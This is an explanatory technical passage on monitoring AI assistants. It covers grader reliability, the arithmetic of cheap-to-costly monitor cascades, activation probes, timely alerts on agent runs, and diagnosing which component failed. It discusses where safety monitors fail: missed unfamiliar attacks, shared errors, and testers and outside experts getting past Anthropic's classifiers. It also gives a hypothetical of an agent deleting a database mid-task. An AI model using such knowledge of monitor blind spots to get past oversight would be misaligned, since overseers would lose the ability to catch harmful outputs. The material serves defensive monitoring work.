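*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

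The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 allows a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, which is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference.

If the faulty pool handles 0.8 per cent of traffic, overall success falls from 90 to 89.76 per cent. If it handles 16 per cent, overall success falls to 85.2 per cent. (A routing fault at Anthropic in 2025 affected these shares of one model's requests, at its start and at its worst.)

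| Comparison | Success rates | Graded answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic before and after, 0.8% affected | 90% and 89.76% | about 248,000 |
| All traffic before and after, 16% affected | 90% and 85.2% | about 735 |
| Healthy pool and faulty pool | 90% and 60% | about 29 |

Customers who reach the faulty pool get equally poor service in all three rows. But *n* depends on the square of the difference, so diluting a 30-point difference to a quarter of a point multiplies *n* by more than 8,000.

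#### Splitting traffic by component

The 29-answer comparison also localises the fault, because it shows which pool is doing worse. It requires a log of which pool produced each reply. The shop can split its own records the same way, by prompt version, retrieved document, tool or language. A split won't reveal a fault that every slice shares, or one that depends on a property nobody recorded.

Testing many pools separately produces more false alarms. If engineers test 50 healthy pools, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they should expect two or three, and the chance of at least one is about 92 per cent. Lowering the chance for each pool to 0.1 per cent keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 per cent. This raises the number of answers needed from 29 to about 63 per pool, or 3,150 for all 50, which is still far below 248,000.

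Splitting the traffic too finely removes the saving. Dividing each pool's traffic by ten languages and four message lengths makes 2,000 slices. To keep the same protection against false alarms, each slice needs about 94 graded answers, or 188,000 in total. Starting with the few components most likely to fail separately, and splitting further only where a difference appears, is better.

#### A monitor at a large retailer

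*MOSS* (Nesen, Reddy et al., 2026) describes a monitor that the American retailer Target had run for more than six months. It checks product recommendations, search results and offers, but the method would also apply to a chatbot's answers. Every four hours it samples products, and OpenAI's o3 model scores each recommended item's fit from 1 to 10. Low scores trigger alerts, and a second prompt sorts them by type of failure.

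Engineers used the monitor to find two confirmed defects. One was a calculation error that spoiled recommendations for rarely viewed items in a few categories. Average clicks and sales could easily have hidden this problem because the items received so little traffic, but the alerts clustered in the affected categories. The other defect was in the step that fills empty places in a list of suggestions. That step offered an adult horror paperback alongside a children's board book. In an offline comparison on the same 99 products, a new version cut the share of flagged pairs from 41.6 to 9.8 per cent. The same grader found the problem and measured the improvement, so any blind spots would affect both results.

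To detect drift, Target compares each run with the previous seven days and issues a warning if the average score drops by 1.5 points. It also compares the last seven days with the last 30, because a slow decline would lower the seven-day baseline along with the scores. Its operators chose these limits by judgement, and Nesen and colleagues haven't yet measured how quickly the checks detect drift or how often they raise false alarms.

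### How reliable model graders are

Among 419 recommendations that people had also judged, Target's grader flagged 58 per cent of the poor ones and 12 per cent of the acceptable ones. With an earlier prompt, it had flagged 75 and 13 per cent. The company accepted the lower detection rate partly because staff couldn't review all the alerts. People also find the task hard. Two expert reviewers agreed on 85 per cent of the full set, but much of that agreement could have happened by chance, since most recommendations were acceptable. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.49.

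Such errors shrink every difference the monitor measures. If *d* is the grader's detection rate and *f* its false-alarm rate, a real change in the failure rate appears in the grades multiplied by *d* − *f*. With Target's figures, that factor is about 0.47, so a real rise of 10 points appears as a rise of less than 5. If a grader with these error rates marked the answers in the server example, the direct comparison would need about 139 answers per pool instead of 29, and the comparison diluted to 0.8 per cent would need about 1.7 million instead of 248,000. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the two error rates into the estimate. That can correct the size of a measured change, but it doesn't make up for having too few answers.

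Other graders have done better. *DART* (2026) tested how well DeepSeek-Chat could judge whether a retrained model's answers had become more harmful. Across 200 cases, it detected 80 per cent of the harmful ones with a precision of 84.5 per cent. Its agreement with human judgement, measured by kappa, was 0.66, close to the 0.72 between two people. Live traffic would probably contain a smaller share of harmful cases, which would lower the precision. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), however, cites research from 2024 in which grader models often failed to detect answers that researchers had deliberately made worse.

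*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest comparison, with about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. On MT-Bench, a set of paired answers that experts had compared, a grader that agreed with the experts 85 per cent of the time had a kappa of only about 0.5. The raw percentage excludes ties, which may account for part of the gap between the two figures. Two graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, were highly consistent when they judged the same pairs again, but clearly favoured an answer because of its position.

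A steady bias does less damage to drift monitoring than to a ranking of models, because it affects last month's grades and this month's alike. The greater danger is a change in the grader, which can look like a change in quality. If the false-alarm rate of Target's grader rose by one percentage point, quality would appear to fall by about 2 points, eight times the quarter-point drop in the server example. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that replacing the grader can move scores even when the answers stay the same, and that a newer release isn't reliably more accurate. Asking one grader several times helps little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. With the smallest model they tested, a majority of five votes raised accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent.

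Instructions that improve one grader can also make another much worse. When Nesen and colleagues gave GPT-5 the prompt they had tuned for o3, its ability to tell poor recommendations from acceptable ones fell almost to chance. The best safeguard is to keep a set of old answers and have the grader mark them again regularly. If the marks change, the grader has changed, and the shop should recalibrate it before looking for a fault in the assistant.

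## When should a cheap monitor pass a case to a costlier one?

Staff who grade 100 exchanges a day (an exchange is a user's message and the model's answer) can tell that an assistant has become slightly worse, but if one exchange in 10,000 contains a dangerous reply, they will see one only about every hundred days. To stop such replies, an operator has to check every exchange. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that a monitor as capable as the model it checks could double the cost of the service.

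A monitor cascade avoids most of that cost by checking every exchange with a cheap monitor and passing only those with a suspicion score above a threshold to a costly one. The costly monitor scores the exchange again, and if that score is above a second threshold, the system acts, usually by refusing to answer. The operator sets both thresholds.

The cheap monitor's threshold can be loose because a flag only sends the case to the costlier monitor for review. A harmless user whose message is flagged waits at most a moment while that monitor runs. If every flag led to a refusal, a 10 per cent false-alarm rate would turn away one million of every ten million harmless requests. The costlier monitor's threshold has to be much stricter because users notice its mistakes.

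### What a cascade catches and costs

Let *c*₁ be the cost of one check by the cheap monitor, *c*₂ the cost of one check by the costly monitor, and *e* the share of exchanges that the cheap monitor passes on. The average cost per exchange is

*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

A harmful exchange has to trigger both monitors, so the cascade's detection rate is

*r*₁ × *r*₂,

where *r*₁ is the cheap monitor's detection rate and *r*₂ is the costly monitor's rate on the harmful exchanges that reach it. That can differ from its rate on all harmful exchanges. If the cheap monitor misses mainly the subtle ones, the rest are easier to recognise and *r*₂ will be higher.

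Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The cheap monitor detects 95 per cent of the harmful exchanges and flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The costly monitor detects 90 per cent and flags 0.5 per cent, and it costs three times as much per check. Assume for now that their errors are independent.

The cheap monitor passes on 950 harmful exchanges and about a million harmless ones. The costly monitor then flags 855 of the harmful exchanges and about 5,000 of the harmless ones, so the precision is 855/5,855, or about 15 per cent.

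| Arrangement | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Precision | Cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor alone | 950 | about 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Costly monitor alone | 900 | about 50,000 | 1.8% | 3 |
| Cascade | 855 | about 5,000 | 15% | 1.3 |

The cascade catches fewer harmful exchanges than either monitor would alone, because a harmful exchange goes undetected if either monitor misses it. But it raises a tenth as many false alarms as the costly monitor and costs less than half as much.

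The operator can recover some of the lost detections by loosening either monitor's threshold. Suppose a looser threshold lets the cheap monitor detect 99 per cent of harmful exchanges but makes it flag 30 per cent of harmless ones. The cascade then catches 891 harmful exchanges, 36 more than before, and its cost rises from 1.3 to 1.9. Each extra catch takes about 56,000 extra checks by the costly monitor. Loosening the costly monitor's threshold instead may be better. If that monitor could detect 95 per cent of harmful exchanges at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the cascade would catch about 900 at the original cost, with 10,000 false alarms. The costly monitor alone raises 50,000 false alarms to catch as many.

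A cascade costs less than sending every case straight to the costly monitor only if the share of cases the cheap monitor passes on, *e*, is below 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂, which is two-thirds in this example.

### Anthropic's cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed public account of a cascade built for a commercial model. It describes monitors that Anthropic trained to recognise exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The costly monitor is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the cheap one is an internal model about a third of its size and cost. The cheap monitor passes about 10 per cent of traffic to the costly one.

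If the cheap monitor's check costs 1, the costly monitor's costs 3, and the cheap monitor passes on a tenth of cases, the average cost per case is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3. The cheap monitor accounts for about 77 per cent of this (1/1.3) because it runs on every case. Running the costly monitor on all traffic would cost 3, so the cascade would be expected to reduce costs by a factor of 2.3. Cunningham and colleagues report a reduction by a factor of 5.4, but they compare the cascade with an older single monitor. The newer costly monitor alone already cost a third as much as the older one, so the cascade itself accounts for a factor of about 1.8.

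To find out whether the cascade weakened the protection, Anthropic paid people to try to get past it. The testers tried to get answers to eight questions about such weapons, and a method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five. The later version in the table uses an activation probe as its cheap monitor instead.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Share of live traffic flagged | Cost (single monitor = 100) |
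|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single monitor | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 100 |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 18.5 |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 2.3 |

The rates with and without the cascade are almost identical, so these tests provide no evidence that the cascade weakened protection. But two and five discoveries are too few to rule out a large difference. The probe version's better figure is also weak evidence, because testers would have found at most one vulnerability about half the time even if that version were exactly as vulnerable as the earlier cascade. Discoveries against the earlier cascade also took less time on average than those against the single monitor. Experts outside the paid programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found general methods of getting past it.

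### Activation probes

When the cheap monitor takes 77 per cent of the budget, passing on fewer exchanges saves little. Halving *e*, the share passed on, from 10 to 5 per cent would reduce the total cost only from 1.3 to 1.15. Using a cheaper first check, such as an activation probe that costs almost nothing to run, would save far more.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. They already exist by the time the model produces its next word. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

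*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*).

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and the function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe covering every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

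One odd word can raise the probe's score, so Anthropic's researchers average the score over 16 tokens during training. The probe must also score every token, although the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Harmful and harmless exchanges may open with the same innocent sentences, and ordinary training would push the score for those sentences towards 50 per cent. The researchers therefore give most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so that it can score an innocent opening as harmless without a penalty.

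On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing, a probe inside Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed the smaller of Anthropic's two trained monitors and almost matched the larger, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. In the version built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a second, more compute-intensive monitor. The final score for those exchanges gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the second monitor 0.45, so the probe's evidence still counts.

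The formula for average computing accounts for the saving. With *c*₁ close to zero, the average is 0.055 × 3 = 0.165, about an eighth of 1.3, which matches the fraction the researchers report. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the extra computing at roughly 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The 0.05 per cent flag rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the monitors scored real traffic without affecting users. At ten million exchanges a day, that rate would produce 5,000 flags daily. The flag rate alone gives neither the false-alarm rate nor the precision, because both depend on how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful.

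Other monitors read the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, though this text is becoming a less dependable signal.

#### Google's middle band

Kramár and colleagues at Google trained probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The system clears a request if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. It sends only the requests in between to a second language model prompted to judge them.

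This arrangement avoids further checks on obvious attacks as well as obviously harmless requests. But a probe score above the upper threshold now directly affects the user, so that threshold can't be as loose as Anthropic's.

The cascade had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone when the language model judged about 8 per cent of cases, although the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade could outperform Gemini 2.5 Flash monitoring every request, at about a fiftieth of the cost. By the formula, that cost corresponds to passing on about 2 per cent of requests, if they are of average length.

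Long inputs were the main difficulty. If a probe averages its score over a 50,000-word document, one harmful paragraph hardly changes the result. Probes trained on short requests therefore did poorly on long ones, and training on long ones cost more than ten times as much. One of Google's solutions was to use the highest score anywhere in the text instead of an average. This improved results on long inputs, but none of the techniques did much against attackers who adapt to the monitor. Google used the findings when it put probes into its public Gemini products.

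#### OpenAI's topic filter

A monitor that uses little compute can also be given an easier task than the monitor it passes cases to. Cunningham and colleagues cite the biology monitor that OpenAI described in its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent. Its first tier only determines whether the content is about biology. If it is, a classifier that uses more compute runs.

A topic is usually easier to recognise than harmful intent, which should help keep *r*₁ high. The disadvantage is that *e* depends on what people talk about. Few conversations on a general chatbot concern biology, but at a university's biology department nearly all of them would, and the cascade would then cost more than running the expensive classifier on everything.

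### Catching an agent in time

An agent can delete a database at step 8 of a task and finish normally at step 20. A monitor that flags the run only at step 20 detects the failure too late to prevent it. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) proposes a measure of timely detection called the Early Intervention Rate. This is the share of detected harmful runs in which the first alert comes at the step where the agent goes wrong or within the next three steps. An earlier alert doesn't count, because the agent has not yet done anything wrong.

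A study tested monitors on coding-agent runs that language models had generated from 127 security incident patterns. One monitor, a set of 847 rules that search for suspicious patterns, detected 86 per cent of the harmful runs. Its Early Intervention Rate was 0.23, about the same as the 0.24 expected from alerts at random moments. More than three-quarters of its alerts came while the agent was still writing harmless code. It therefore gave well-timed alerts on about 20 per cent of the harmful runs (0.86 × 0.23). Another detector, which judged what the agent's actions meant, had an Early Intervention Rate of 0.89.

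Premature alerts are a particular problem in a cascade. The costly monitor will examine the harmless opening and rightly clear it. If the cheap monitor raises only one alert per run, nothing will check the step that does the damage. The costly monitor's check also uses up some of the three steps, unless the agent has to wait for the result.

Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-matching monitors as a class are unsuitable for overseeing agents as they work. Their evidence is too narrow to support this, since it comes from a few monitors and from generated runs that are tidier than real logs. Their measure is still useful, because the usual detection rate would have made the 847 rules look good.

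### What the cheap monitor misses

The costly monitor never receives the harmful exchanges that the cheap monitor misses, so improving it cannot recover the 50 missed in the worked example. A detection rate of 95 per cent applies only to the kinds of harm in the test, and the rate for a new kind may be far lower.

In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) removed one kind of website attack at a time from the training data and tested whether the monitors would still pass it on. The cheap monitor sent the most suspicious 20 per cent of traffic to the costly one, Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text.

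The result depended heavily on the cheap monitor. For path traversal, in which a request tries to reach files outside the folders a site makes public, Jev alone caught 99 per cent of the attacks. When ModernBERT, a small language model trained on the other kinds of attack, screened requests first, the cascade caught 79 per cent. With a simpler model that counts short sequences of characters in its place, the cascade caught 19 per cent. The simpler model flagged 97 per cent of the same attacks when its training had included other path traversal attacks.

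A monitor can escalate more requests and still miss more attacks. Kisielewicz and colleagues compared ModernBERT and Jev as first-stage monitors, using thresholds fitted to known attacks, and projected the results for a site with ten million requests a day, 10,000 of them path-traversal attacks. ModernBERT would escalate about 99,000 requests and miss 6,509 of the attacks, while Jev would escalate about 61,000 and miss 248.

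A cheap monitor can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar cases. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found this with attempts to get past a chatbot's safeguards, in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* Their cheap monitors relied on word frequencies and gave almost no weight to words absent from the training data. As a result, 72 per cent of attacks from unfamiliar sources received a confident "harmless" verdict and never reached the costly monitor. A middle band like Google's doesn't escalate such cases, because it passes on only those with uncertain scores.

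A cheap monitor that doesn't learn from examples of attacks may avoid this problem. When Kisielewicz and colleagues ran a standard set of hand-written security rules before Jev, the cascade caught at least 89 per cent of each kind of attack they had withheld. But it caught only 73 per cent of 423 recently published attacks, while Jev alone caught 98 per cent. Many of the attacks the cascade missed bypass a login with requests that look like ordinary use.

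In the worked example, the 50 misses are spread among 9 million cleared exchanges. The operator could run the costly monitor on a random 1 per cent of these, which would add about 2 per cent to the total cost. This would find one missed exchange roughly every two days and raise 450 false alarms a day. The operator would learn more by testing the cheap monitor on kinds of harm withheld from its training before relying on it.

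### Errors that the monitors share

The worked example assumed that the two monitors' errors are independent, which is optimistic. Both may make the same mistake, which plant engineers would call a common-cause failure. For example, both may classify a harmless question about pesticide poisoning as dangerous, especially if the same company trained them on the same data.

In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) state the general rule using likelihood ratios. A monitor's likelihood ratio is its detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate, and measures how strongly a flag points to harm. In the example, the ratio is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 for the cheap monitor and 0.90/0.005 = 180 for the costly one. If their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 1,710. Since harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1, the odds that an exchange flagged by both monitors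 is harmful are 0.171 to 1, which gives the precision of 15 per cent.

If everything that triggers the costly monitor also triggers the cheap one, the cheap monitor's flag adds no evidence. The combined ratio falls to 180 and the precision to 1.8 per cent, with 50,000 false alarms instead of 5,000. The cascade still saves money, but it is no more accurate than the costly monitor alone. Partial overlap also lowers precision. If the costly monitor flags 2 per cent of the harmless exchanges that reach it, instead of 0.5 per cent, there are 20,000 false alarms and the precision is about 4 per cent.

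Anthropic's figures suggest that the two stages of its cascade make many of the same errors. If their errors were independent and the first stage passed on a tenth of traffic, the cascade should have flagged about a tenth as much traffic as the single monitor. It flagged 0.036 per cent, against the single monitor's 0.038 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the underlying models differ and some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attacks. But an operator probably shouldn't count on a cascade to cut false alarms tenfold.

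Monitors that work in different ways share fewer errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a trained monitor were less correlated than those of two trained monitors. Combining the probe with the larger trained monitor also stopped more attacks than combining the two trained monitors. Majhi and colleagues compared a word-frequency model with a small neural network and found that only 23 per cent of their errors overlapped.

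Dissimilar monitors can also reduce final misses, if the system clears a case only when neither of two cheap monitors flags it. Suppose the example had two such monitors, each with a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 2 or 3 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges, instead of 50. They would also send 19 per cent of the harmless exchanges to the costlier monitor, and the cost would rise from 1.3 to about 2.6. If they missed the same exchanges, the second monitor would add to the cost and the system would still miss all 50.

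In *HydroJEV*, Mu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on simulated alarms from a town's water network. An alarm might come from a cyberattack, a burst pipe, a faulty sensor or an unusual but normal change in demand. Their system accepted a harmless explanation only if Jev and a short set of hand-written rules gave the same one, and sent every other alarm to a large language model. This cut the number of alarms sent to the language model by 35 to 38 per cent without loss of accuracy. That reduction is much smaller than in Anthropic's cascade, where about nine exchanges in ten never reach the costly monitor.

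### Whether a cascade can beat its better monitor

In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) tested cascades on ordinary software decisions, such as matching a customer's request to one of 150 purposes. A cheap model answered when it was confident and otherwise passed the question to a second model. Of 28 cascades that used Jev or Google's Gemma-4-31B as the second model, none was more accurate than the better of its two models by a statistically significant margin. Two cascades with weaker second models were, but both were less accurate than Jev alone.

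A cascade's gain in accuracy over its cheap model equals the fraction of questions passed on (*e*) times the difference in accuracy between the two models on those questions. The cascade can beat its costly model only if the cheap model is more accurate than the costly one on the questions it keeps. This is uncommon, but it could explain Google's result. The probe had trained on examples of cyber misuse, while the language model had only instructions.

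The realistic aim of a cascade, in which a cheap model passes some cases to a costlier one, is to match the costly model's accuracy for less money. One cheap model was 86.3 per cent accurate alone and passed 30 per cent of requests to Gemma. The pair reached 94.2 per cent, the same as Gemma alone, at 37 per cent of the cost. That cheap model had been developed from one trained on the same kind of request. Without such an advantage, a cascade may save nothing. One that put a slow model in front of Jev cost more than seven times as much as Jev alone and was no more accurate. The same arithmetic applies to safety monitors, although these models weren't safety monitors and accuracy on everyday requests is weak evidence of how well a model detects rare harm.

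#### What a score means

A threshold works as intended only if the monitor's scores stay calibrated, so that, for example, 90 per cent of the cases it scores at 0.9 really are harmful. Developers often adjust a model's confidence with a single number called a temperature, fitted on test data. Rafe and Das found that the temperature stored with one model, Kev-9B, raised the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 5 to 38 percentage points on questions with 150 possible answers. A model this poorly calibrated, used as a monitor with a fixed threshold, would escalate far too many cases.

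The probability that a score implies also depends on how common attacks are. Kisielewicz and colleagues calibrated their monitors as if attacks and harmless requests were equally common. If only one request in a thousand is an attack, a calibrated score of 0.9 means a probability of about 0.9 per cent. They recommend setting the threshold by the share of harmless traffic that the costlier monitor can handle, a method that depends only on how the scores rank requests. Even then, one threshold may not suit every service. With a threshold meant to escalate 5 per cent of harmless requests, Jev escalated none from 11 of the 21 websites with enough traffic to compare. It escalated 88 per cent from another site because the site's own software kept sending a stray pair of brackets.

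## What does it take to tell which part has failed?

A monitor can flag a refund paid on day 45, but the refund doesn't show whether the model, the prompt, the document index or something else is at fault. To find out, engineers run tests that each involve some parts and leave out others, then compare the results. The theory of when this works comes from circuit repair and machine control, and it applies only partly to the shop's assistant. Unlike a refund tool, a prompt can't fail on its own, because it does nothing until a model reads it.

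### Fault signatures

Suppose the assistant has started to get refund decisions wrong. The engineers have five suspects: the model, the pool of servers that normally answers the shop's requests, the system prompt, the document index and the refund tool. They also have a set of refund questions with known answers, and can reach other servers by choosing a different region. They run five tests:

1. the bare model on the suspect servers, with the returns policy pasted into each question and no system prompt, index or tools
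2. the bare model on other servers
3. the whole assistant on other servers, with the tool stubbed (replaced by a dummy that records each call and pays nothing)
4. the same as test 3, but with saved copies of the right documents in place of the index
5. the refund tool alone, called by a script

A fault's signature is the pattern of tests that it makes fail. In the table, 1 means that the test fails.

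| Fault | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Server pool | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Document index | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refund tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) describes localisation as recognising which signature matches the results. All five signatures differ, so the tests can identify any single fault. Without test 4, a faulty prompt and a faulty index would each cause only test 3 to fail. Repeating the other tests wouldn't help, because both faults produce the same results on them.

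Engineers call faults isolable if the available measurements are enough to tell them apart. They can often check this before anything breaks, using a description of which measurements each fault affects. *A Realistic Simulation Testbed of A Turbocharged Spark-Ignited Engine System* (2020) ran this check on a model of a car engine and found two pairs of faults that its sensors couldn't distinguish. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) proves more generally, for a class of control systems, that if a fault's effect on the measurements overlaps with the effects that engineers need to exclude, no processing of those measurements can isolate the fault in that state of the system.

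#### Two faults at once

When two parts are faulty at once, every test that would fail because of either fault alone normally fails. Faults in the prompt and index together give 00110, the same as a prompt fault alone. Faults in the model and prompt give 11110, the same as a model fault alone. Of the ten pairs, four look like a single fault, and three of those four include the model. The other six have their own patterns.

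Test 2 is useful only when two parts fail at once. The other four tests can tell single faults apart, but without test 2, a faulty server pool and a faulty prompt together would look like a faulty model.

The simplest way to find a hidden fault is to repair the visible one and run the tests again. Once the shop has corrected its prompt, a faulty index will still fail test 3. Adding a sixth test that searches the index directly and checks the pages it returns would reveal both faults at once. The prompt has no equivalent test, because any test of it needs a model.

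More measurements generally help. *Fault detection and diagnosis* (2019) states that in linear systems, where effects add up, engineers can usually separate any number of simultaneous faults if they have at least as many measurements as faults and outside disturbances combined. The shop has five tests for five faults, but pass/fail results leave out the size of the effect, which scores would include. If the bare model loses 20 points and the whole assistant loses 30, the prompt might account for the other 10, provided the losses add up.

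### Minimal sets of suspects

Matching signatures also assumes that every test involving a faulty part will fail. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) proposed a method that doesn't need this assumption. It requires only a description of how the parts behave when they work.

Each failed test gives a conflict set, a group of parts that can't all be working. A diagnosis must include at least one part from every conflict set. Reiter keeps only the minimal diagnoses, those in which every part is needed to explain the failures.

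Suppose only tests 3 and 4 fail, and the other servers are sound. Test 3 used the model, the prompt and the index, so at least one of them is faulty. Test 4 used only the model and the prompt, so at least one of those is faulty. The minimal diagnoses are therefore the model alone and the prompt alone. The prompt and the index could both be faulty, but that diagnosis isn't minimal, because the prompt alone explains both failures.

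The signature table, by contrast, attributes the pattern 00110 to the prompt and rules out the model because it passed tests 1 and 2. Reiter's method does not rule out the model, because a faulty part can pass some tests. For example, a new model version might apply the refund rule correctly to a short question but fail to apply it after a two-page system prompt.

Cordier, Dague and colleagues' paper *A comparative analysis of AI and control theory approaches to model-based diagnosis* traces the disagreement to two assumptions that control engineers usually leave unstated: that a fault makes every test involving the faulty part fail, and that faults never cancel each other out. Under those assumptions, the two methods are equivalent. The first assumption is reasonable for a dead server but often wrong for a language model, so a passed test makes a fault in the model less likely but doesn't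 rule it out.

Allowing for several faults also makes the search much larger. Five parts that may each be sound or faulty give 32 combinations, and 20 parts give more than a million. Reiter's procedure avoids listing them all by building diagnoses from the conflict sets, starting with the smallest diagnoses. The version he published could miss some diagnoses, an error that Smith and Wilkerson helped to correct.

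### Choosing the next test

Engineers rarely need to run every test. In the same year as Reiter's paper, de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, gave a rule for choosing the next one. They measure uncertainty about the fault by its entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the current probability of each possible diagnosis. Entropy is highest when all the diagnoses are equally likely and zero when only one remains. The best next test is the one expected to leave the least entropy.

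Suppose someone edited the prompt yesterday. The engineers give the prompt a 50 per cent probability of being at fault, the index 20, the server pool 15, the model 10 and the tool 5. If there is one fault and the signatures are reliable, each test should reduce the entropy by this much:

| Test | Chance of failing | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare model, suspect servers | 25% | 0.81 |
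| 2. Bare model, other servers | 10% | 0.47 |
| 3. Whole assistant, tool stubbed | 80% | 0.72 |
| 4. The same, saved documents | 60% | 0.97 |
| 5. Tool alone | 5% | 0.29 |

Test 4 is the best one to run first because its result is the hardest to predict. If it fails, the fault is in the prompt or the model, and test 2 shows which. If it passes, test 3 shows whether the index is at fault, and if it isn't, test 1 shows whether it is the server pool or the tool. This takes 2.2 tests on average instead of five. Choosing tests this way ignores how long each one takes. A script that checks the tool in a second may be worth running first, even if it will probably pass.

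For parts in a row, the rule amounts to measuring where the fault is about equally likely to lie on either side. De Kleer and Williams consider a chain of four inverters, components that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. If the input is right, the output is wrong and all four are equally likely to be faulty, the best place to measure next is the middle. If the first inverter has a 2.5 per cent chance of being faulty and the others 1 per cent, measuring just after the first is slightly better.

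Another of de Kleer and Williams's examples shows that a good procedure can give a wrong diagnosis a high probability before it reaches the right one. They deliberately gave a circuit of three multipliers and two adders two faults that cancel at one of its outputs. After three measurements, the leading diagnosis was that one adder had failed, with a probability of 94 per cent. Two more measurements showed that a multiplier and the *other* adder were faulty. De Kleer and Williams suggest that engineers can stop at a probability of about 90 per cent, or higher if a mistake would be expensive. Engineers who stopped at 90 per cent here would have replaced an adder that was almost certainly sound.

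Such cases also arise in physical systems. Daigle, Koutsoukos and Biswas (2006), in *Multiple Fault Diagnosis in Complex Physical Systems*, warn that faults can mask or compensate for each other, and that assuming a single fault can then lead to a wrong diagnosis or no diagnosis.

### When the tests are noisy

De Kleer and Williams also assume that a measurement gives the same value each time and that faults don't come and go, but neither is true of the assistant. Each test involving the model is a batch of graded answers, and chance can make a faulty part pass or a sound one fail.

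Suppose a fault lowers success on the refund questions from 90 to 60 per cent. A comparison using 29 answers per group, as in the earlier example of a faulty server pool, misses the drop 20 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. A faulty model has to fail four tests to produce its full signature. If the errors are independent, it fails all four only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴), even if the script that checks the tool never makes a mistake. With about 88 answers per group, both error rates fall to 1 per cent and the full signature appears 96 per cent of the time.

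Some test errors matter more than others. If a faulty prompt passes test 4, its pattern changes from 00110 to 00100, and the shop will rebuild an index that works. If test 1 instead raises a false alarm, the pattern becomes 10110, which suggests that the server pool is faulty too.

Updating the probability of each possible cause is safer than ruling causes out. With the 29-answer tests, a pass in test 4 lowers the probability that the prompt is at fault from 50 to 20 per cent. If other evidence still points to the prompt, the shop should repeat test 4 with more questions before moving on.

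Later work on software debugging accounts for intermittent faults, which appear only in some runs, when choosing tests. *Spectrum-Based Sequential Diagnosis*, by Gonzalez-Sanchez, Abreu and colleagues, describes a program that repeatedly picks the test expected to narrow down the possible diagnoses most. It allows for several faults at once. To keep the computation manageable, it estimates the entropy (the uncertainty about which diagnosis is right) from a subset of the possible diagnoses.

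### Why learned systems resist this

More answers reduce the noise, but they don't make the parts independent. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls this problem entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one input to a trained model starts to behave differently, the model's use of all its other inputs may change too. The same can happen when developers add or remove an input or alter a training setting.

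Improving one part of a system can therefore do damage. If a model has learned from a signal that always reads too high, it has adjusted to the error, and its predictions get worse when another team corrects the signal. Sculley and colleagues describe a similar problem when developers train one model to correct another's mistakes. Improving the first model can then harm the whole system, because the second still corrects mistakes that the first no longer makes. They draw on experience and don't report how often this happens.

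#### Repairing one part of a captioning system

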